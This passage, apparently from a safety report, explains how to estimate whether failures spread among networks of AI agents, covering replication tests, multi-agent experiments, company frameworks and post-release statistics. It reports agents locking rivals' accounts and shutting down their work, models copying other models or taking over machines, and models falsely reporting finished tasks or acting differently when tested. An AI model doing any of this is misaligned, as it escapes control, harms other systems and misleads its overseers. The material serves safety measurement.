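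If every skill the benchmark tests is necessary for replication, a model that lacks one of them probably can't replicate by itself. Passing every task wouldn't show that a model can replicate, because it might fail when it had to combine the skills.

Ruling out replication in this way also depends on the list being right. Every model in the 2025 tests failed to fool a simple identity check with a fabricated photo ID, which suggested that they would struggle to open financial accounts. But the agents in the 2026 replication studies took over machines instead of renting them, so they didn't need money. Claude copied an open-weight model, so it didn't need to steal its own weights. The 2025 scores are out of date too, since those models struggled to install themselves on new machines, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 usually managed to install another model in Palisade's tests.

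End-to-end tests run the whole chain, so they include the mistakes a model makes when it combines steps. They also give a success rate for calculating R, at least for the machines in the test. But one weak step can hide how well the model does on the others. If a model completes three steps 95% of the time and a fourth 10% of the time, it completes the whole chain in about 9% of runs. Raising the fourth step to 80% would raise the total to about 69%. A developer who also tests the steps separately can see how close the model is to a jump like this.

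### Testing agents in groups

Some failures appear only when agents share a task or a resource. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on the same game at the same time, and 18 chose the same name for their code branch. In another, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

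The flood of requests could have been a common-cause failure or a loop in which a fuller queue made agents try more often. Testers could find out which by adding agents without adding capacity and checking whether each agent sends requests more often.

The researchers also gave three copies of one model the same program to convert, each into a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. Each agent assumed the others were sabotaging it. The agents locked each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Each agent's defence gave the others a reason to escalate. The researchers ran the test for four hours at a time, 120 times per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Because the test had only three agents, it could show conflict growing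 more intense, but not whether it would draw in new agents.

Group tests can also reveal abilities that a single agent lacks. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. This comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the group used about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the parts that both searched, the two methods seemed about equally efficient at finding flaws. But the agents in the group also built tools and specialised. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that OpenAI's agents gained abilities in July by using attack methods that others had posted. A skills test on one agent could miss abilities gained this way.

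A safeguard that makes agents slower to adopt each other's claims needs its own group test, because it might stop the Marigold tracer but also lead agents to ignore true information, such as a correct warning from another agent. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice that they could get right only by sharing facts that individual members held. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other models 17% to 36%.

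To find out whether connections between agents cause a failure, testers should run the same agents with the routes between them open and with them closed. If the failure occurs just as often with the routes closed, it has a common cause. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, used a similar design to study performance. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same across 260 configurations and varied only the model's capability and how the agents coordinated.

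Less controlled tests are better at finding failures nobody thought to look for. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Sap and colleagues gave agents email, lasting memory and control of a computer, and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks, sometimes as attackers. Such tests can add routes to the map, but they do not give a rate for calculating R.

### What company safety frameworks require

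AI companies publish safety policies that state which capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that in August 2024 the thresholds in these policies included autonomous replication. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta now have no threshold at which self-replication alone triggers safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. The first version put a model in a higher risk class if it had skills that precede replication, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic later reduced this to a "checkpoint". Yet when it published its tests on household devices in October 2026, it warned that "A replicator like this would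 be challenging to shut down", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July policy as current.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places replication in a group of research topics for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests, separate from the three areas of capability it tracks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, comes closer to covering replication. Its highest tier for loss of control includes a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", but OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

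Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model copying itself out of the company as a security problem. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* mentions replication as a way people could lose control of AI, but says that tests for such scenarios are too immature to set a threshold.

| Company | Treatment of self-replication | Nearest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | Report on capabilities, monitoring and overall risk for models in high-stakes settings |
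| OpenAI | Research topic, and part of an exploratory tier | Do not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Google | Covered by security measures | Assess risk regularly once a model might be able to undermine human control |
| Meta | Emerging scenario without a threshold | Continue research; test whether models can evade evaluation and monitoring |

None of these thresholds depends on how many further cases a failure causes. A product like the office agent could have an R of 1.6 for a false instruction and still be below all of them.

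A company may prefer to track harm directly instead of testing for replication, because a model that can copy itself but do little else might be no worse than a persistent spam program. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that developers can't describe every harmful use of replication in advance. This objection is stronger because replication can turn a fault that is minor in one system into a serious one across thousands.

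### How the assessment can fail

Tests with few agents can underestimate growth. Over two days, an affected office agent would reach 16 others, but in a test with ten agents it can reach only nine. If agents that ignore the tracer once always ignore it, the test gives an R of 0.54 instead of 0.96. Agents' behaviour can also change with group size. When Anthropic increased its game-building groups from 10 agents to 80, the share of code changes that agents managed to combine fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Testers should therefore try several group sizes and see whether the estimates change.

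Testers can look for unnoticed channels by closing every channel on the map and planting the tracer again. If the tracer still turns up in another agent, the map is incomplete. But a test network will not contain every channel that customers have. An employee might paste one agent's report into another company's agent, which would not appear as a software connection.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In RepliBench, some models noticed that the environment was simulated and then refused the task, while others reported finishing work they had not started. A low score can therefore reflect reluctance instead of inability. Meta's framework includes the possibility that a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour after release. For the office agent, the testers can plant the tracer in the pilot's real work, which has fewer signs of a test,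 and compare the adoption rate there with the rate in the simulated sessions. If adoption is much higher in real work, they should use that figure.

Even a cooperative model can score too low if the testers give it poor tools or too few tries. In a 2024 review of its own testing, Anthropic found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts. OpenAI's governance framework treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. An outsider who puts more effort into the same model may get it to do more than the developer did.

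A correct estimate can become outdated after release. Google reassesses a new version if its capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement. Meta presumes that a model with minor changes, including some added tools, has the same risk level as before. These rules suit thresholds based on capability, but R can rise while the model stays the same. If an update let the office agent write in a shared calendar that four more agents read each day, R would rise from 0.96 to 1.44. The company should repeat the assessment whenever it adds a route, changes the model or lets notes last longer, and before the share of staff with an agent exceeds the level it tested.

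## Checking the judgement once a system is running

After release, a company can check its estimate of R against real cases. The earliest cases are the most useful because a brake applied then can still prevent most of the harm, but a few cases leave a wide range of possible values for R.

### From a growth rate to R

A log of incidents gives cases per day, and the generation time converts their growth into R, as *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* explains. If every case caused its further cases exactly T days later, new cases would multiply by R every T days. New cases that grow at a rate r per day multiply by e^(rT) in the same time, so

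R = e^(rT)

*Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses this formula for two mosquito-borne viruses. In practice generation times vary, and *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* warns that the result depends strongly on how they vary. If agents pass a failure on steadily and lose it at random moments, the formula becomes R = 1 + rT. In both versions, R is above 1 whenever r is above zero, so an analyst who is sure that cases come from spread can tell growth from decline without knowing T.

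Suppose a firm uses the office agent, and staff find twelve agents repeating a false claim about a supplier. Four picked it up in the first four days and eight in the next four. New cases doubled in four days, so r is about 0.17 a day. With a generation time of two days, R is about 1.4 by either formula. With a generation time of a week, R would be 3.4 by the first formula and 2.2 by the second.

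Chance adds more uncertainty, because counts of four and then eight are compatible with anything from a halving of the underlying rate to a ninefold rise. With a two-day generation time, the 95% range for R is about 0.7 to 3.0. This range is too narrow because it is calculated as if the cases were independent, and one widely read file could account for most of the eight.

With 40 and 80 cases instead of four and eight, the range would shrink to about 1.2 to 1.7, which is clearly growth. At the current pace, the firm would reach those 120 cases in another 12 days, and nearly a third of its 400 agents would by then have taken up the claim. It makes more sense to take an easy step to slow the spread at 12 cases than to wait for a better estimate.

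Epidemiologists often borrow the generation time from earlier outbreaks. *The transmissibility estimation of influenza with early stage data of small-scale outbreaks* could not estimate it from its data on outbreaks in Changsha, China, so it used two published averages, 2.7 and 2.9 days. Operators of AI agents will usually have to measure the generation time themselves.

### Tracing who passed it on

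If the logs record who wrote each text an agent read, the operator can directly count how many further cases each case caused. *A novel approach to estimating ℛt through infection networks* did this for COVID-19 by averaging the number of people each infected person went on to infect. Suppose the firm's logs show that two of the twelve agents were seeds, and that the first five cases passed the claim to seven others. R is 7/5, or 1.4, with a 95% range of about 0.6 to 2.9. Counting is no more precise than estimating R from growth, but it does not require a generation time, and it also identifies the seeds and any hub.

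The count should include only cases that began long enough ago to have finished passing the claim on. Traced generation times are similarly skewed early in a growing outbreak, when most of the logged transmissions are quick ones because the slow ones have not happened yet. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* therefore distinguishes the intervals that occur from those a typical case would produce. If the traces gave an average of 1.5 days when the true average was two, the estimate of R from growth would fall from 1.4 to 1.3.

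### Growth without spread

The growth formula gives an R above 1 for any rising count, even if no case caused another. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to AI Index figures quoted by RockCyber. Assuming a generation time of one month, that 55% rise gives an R of 1.04. This R is meaningful only if incidents cause one another, which can't be determined from a list of incidents.

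More people use AI each year, which would raise the count of incidents even if nothing else changed. The AI Incident Database's editors (2026) describe their collection as a fraction of actual incidents, so the count would also rise if a larger share were reported. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the figures for past years keep changing. TechRound (2026) reports another count of the same database, which found 346 incidents in 2025. More than half were deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people. Some of the growth may come from schemes spreading from person to person, since the editors see the same scam template in different countries, but scammers could also have come up with similar schemes independently.

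An operator with access to its own system can separate these explanations. It can account for growth in users by dividing the number of cases by the number of active agents. This correction is incomplete because, if the failure spreads, adding agents also gives each case more places to spread, which raises the number of cases per agent.

To tell whether failures are becoming more common or people are just reporting more of them, the operator can examine the same number of randomly chosen sessions every week, using the same method. If reports triple while the share of faulty sessions in the sample stays level, people are noticing more of the failures that occur. Reports of computer viruses rose for this reason in the weeks before the Michelangelo virus was due to activate.

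A steady supply of independent seeds can look like an outbreak even when R is below 1. Suppose one seed appears in each generation and R is 0.8. Successive generations contain 1, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0 cases on average, and the number levels off at five. Tracing each case to its source distinguishes this from an outbreak, because new cases without an earlier source keep appearing.

When the cause is shared, cases usually begin close together in agents that have the same version or read the same document. These include agents that had no contact with other affected ones. Withdrawing the version or document stops new cases. The operator can also compare agents that read an affected agent's text with similar agents that did not. If 15% of the readers and 1% of the others repeat the false claim, most of those readers probably got it from the text. If the rate is 15% in both groups, the agents got the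 claim somewhere else.

### Estimating spread from timing alone

Sometimes the only record is a list of the times at which events happened. Financial researchers have tried to work out from such lists how many price changes are reactions to earlier price changes. They use the Hawkes model, which scientists first applied to earthquakes and their aftershocks. In this model, the expected rate of events is a background rate plus a contribution from each past event, and each contribution fades with time.

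The total contribution of one event is the *branching ratio*, n, which is the same quantity as R. When n is below 1 and the background is steady, n is also the share of events that earlier events triggered. Each seed produces an average total of 1/(1 − n) events, as before, counting itself, so seeds make up 1 − n of all events and triggered events make up the remaining n.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied the model to price changes in the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the flash crash. Using windows of 10 to 30 minutes, they found that the triggered share rose from about 30% in 1998 to more than 70% from 2007 onwards. They attributed the rise to automated trading.

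Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, found no such rise. They used two-month periods and let the influence of each event fade much more slowly, and their estimate of n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. To explain the difference, they generated artificial data in which n was always exactly 1 and analysed it in 30-minute windows, as Filimonov and Sornette had done. The estimate came out below 1 and climbed steadily over the years. Traders had become faster, so more of their reactions fell inside the 30 minutes. A later review, *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), accepts that influence fades slowly, but credits Filimonov and Sornette with the first way of measuring it.

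Long windows carry the opposite risk, because slow changes in the background can show up in the model as triggering. Hardiman and colleagues, for example, had to correct for markets being busiest in the morning and late afternoon.

The same choice would affect an estimate for AI agents. Suppose an affected agent causes 0.5 further cases within an hour through messages, and another 0.6 over the next month through shared files. An analyst using one-hour windows would find an R of 0.5 and call the failure self-limiting, although the true value is 1.1. Month-long windows would capture both routes, but the analyst might then mistake a rise in users for spread. A value near 1 is also a poor warning sign by itself. If Hardiman and colleagues are right, the market stayed near 1 for 14 years, and the flash crash lasted less than an hour of that time.

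### Slow recovery as a warning

Some researchers look for signs that a system is approaching a *tipping point*, a threshold beyond which feedback carries it into a different state. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain that many systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. Recovery slows because the loop gain gets closer to 1. At a gain of 0.5, a deviation halves with each pass through the loop. At 0.9 it takes between six and seven passes to halve, and at 0.99 it takes 69.

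Slow recovery produces two other signs. Each state of the system resembles the previous one more closely, which statisticians measure as *autocorrelation*. New shocks also arrive before earlier ones have faded, so the system fluctuates more. With shocks of constant size, the variance at a gain of 0.99 is about 38 times the variance at 0.5.

An operator can run this test with small, harmless shocks. In the office network, where an agent stays affected for two days on average, the number of agents carrying a planted tracer would halve in about three days if R were 0.5, a week if R were 0.8, and four weeks if R were 0.95. If tracers lasted longer each month, the operator would have reason to look for a new route, even if no harmful failure had yet spread.

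But a system that recovers from a small shock may not recover from a large one. The service in the earlier retry example would clear a backlog of 300 requests in one second, yet a one-minute fault could leave it stuck. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that a rare extreme event, or a fast change in conditions, can tip a system into a different state without warning. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, add that some sudden shifts happen without recovery slowing first, and that recovery in some systems slows without a sudden shift.

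### False alarms

Much of the evidence for these signs comes from systems that researchers already knew had collapsed or changed. Scheffer and colleagues cite a study that found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate changes it examined. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how such a record can mislead. They simulated animal populations in unchanging conditions, with no approaching tipping point. Given enough time, 266 died out by chance. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to have risen in these populations before they died out than in the simulated populations as a whole.

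A population that dies out by chance first has to drift a long way from its normal size. This drift looks like slow recovery, but most populations that start to drift return to normal, so someone who studies only the extinct ones never sees the many false alarms.

In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings estimated how often early warnings of collapse would be wrong. They fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system nearing collapse to each of three data sets, then simulated each model 500 times. They compared rising variance, as a warning sign, with a test of which model fitted better.

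| Data set | False alarms from variance | False alarms from model test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population, 40 observations | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory, 16 observations | 81% | 35% |
| Ice-core record of a glaciation, 121 observations | 93% | 0% |

*(Share of stable systems that set off an alarm, when the alarm catches 90% of approaching collapses)*

These are best-case figures, because the simulated collapses were of the kind the signs are meant to detect. When collapses are rare, even the lowest error rate for variance is too high. If one week in a hundred precedes an outbreak, an alarm that catches 90% of those weeks and goes off in 49% of the others will be right about once in 55 times. A field study of honey bee colonies, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), also found that the signs gave no actionable warning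 of collapse.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, looked for slow recovery in simulated communities of AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, worked in shared factories and dropped out if they ran short of resources. The researchers used instructions to change the values of half the agents. The autocorrelation of population size was 0.985 in ordinary communities and 0.993 when half the agents lacked benevolence, which also made collapse more likely. In the simple loop-gain model, a deviation would take 46 simulated days to halve in the first case and 99 in the second. When half the agents lacked respect for tradition, autocorrelation fell to 0.958 and the communities became more stable.

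The sign therefore moved in the expected direction. But the researchers compared groups of finished runs, and used only runs that had not collapsed. Forecasting whether a single running community will collapse is harder, and the difference between 0.985 and 0.993 would be hard to detect in a short record.

AI operators can run many copies of a system, while ecologists usually have only one lake or climate to observe. Boettiger and Hastings point out that experiments with many copies avoid the bias, provided researchers keep all the results. An operator could run a hundred copies of an agent network, change half of them so that R slowly rises towards 1, and count how often the alarm goes off in each half.

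### Did an indicator foresee the flash crash?

*The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, by Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, presented an indicator in late 2010 called VPIN, which estimates how one-sided trading is. When nearly everyone is selling, firms that normally buy from them risk heavy losses and may withdraw. The paper reported that VPIN rose in the hours and days before the crash. O'Hara told a university newspaper that VPIN had reached "historic levels" at least an hour beforehand.

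Andersen and Bondarenko disputed this in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013). One hour before the crash, the original version of VPIN was lower than it had been on 71 earlier days, or 11.7% of the days in their sample. A later version was lower than it had been on 189 days, or 31.2%. According to their paper *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, the indicator reached its record high only after the crash.

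They also argued that VPIN predicts turbulence mainly because its formula reflects current turbulence. Volatile markets tend to stay volatile for a while, so almost any measure of present activity will appear to predict the near future. After accounting for current trading volume and volatility, they found that VPIN added nothing to the prediction.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that these findings were incorrect. They said they did not advocate the method that Andersen and Bondarenko had attacked, and that independent research supported VPIN. The two sides also disagreed about how to tell purchases from sales in the data, a choice that affects the indicator's value.

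A warning indicator is useful only if it adds to what people can already see, and on that point Andersen and Bondarenko have the stronger case. The inventors had suggested halting trading whenever VPIN entered the top 10% of its past values. By their critics' count, the later version reached that level on about 16% of trading days. An alarm for AI agents should likewise predict outbreaks better than the current number of cases does, and it should be tested with a threshold fixed in advance and every false alarm counted.

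### Staged release as a measurement

Releasing a system to a few users at a time limits the harm if something goes wrong. It also lets the company measure R at several sizes, but only if each stage includes a measurement. A month without failures may mean only that no seed appeared.

Suppose the company now deletes notes every night, which shortens the time an office agent stays affected to one day. With the earlier figures for daily contacts, fidelity and adoption, R is 1.2 (20 × 0.40 × 0.15) times the share of staff who have an agent. At each stage, the testers plant a different tracer every day for 30 days and count the agents that each tracer reaches directly. The table gives typical results.

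| Staff with an agent | R at this stage | Further cases from 30 tracers | Projected R if all staff have one (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.18 | 5 | 0.4 to 2.6 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 14 | 0.6 to 2.0 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 29 | 0.8 to 1.7 |

R crosses 1 when about 83% of staff have an agent. At 40%, a seed leads to about two cases on average, which would probably attract little notice. At 80% it leads to 25. At 100%, one seed could start an outbreak that reaches about 310 of the firm's 1,000 agents.

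The projection assumes that contacts grow in proportion to the number of agents. The second stage can test this, because R should rise by a factor of about 2.7 when the share goes from 15% to 40%. A much larger rise would suggest a hub or a route missing from the map. The pattern of contacts can also change between stages. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* shows that the link between R and the growth rate depends on who has contact with whom, so the company should not reuse one stage's conversion between the two in the next stage.

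Large changes can also happen between two stages. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues varied the share of agents without benevolence, the average size of the community changed abruptly at around 25%. For agents that put extra weight on power, it did so at around 75%. A trial at 10% would have missed both changes, although the researchers tested only steps of 25 percentage points and were not studying staged release.

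Each stage must also last long enough for a failure to spread by the slowest important route. A two-week stage could miss a failure that spreads through a monthly report. If the company has many client firms, it can choose at random which ones move to the next stage first. If cases then rise just as much in the firms that have not moved, the cause is probably something all the firms share, such as a model update or better reporting.

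In this example, the projected range for R still includes 1 even after the 80% stage. To bring the top of that range below 1, the company would have to cut R by a little over 40% before giving the agent to the remaining staff.
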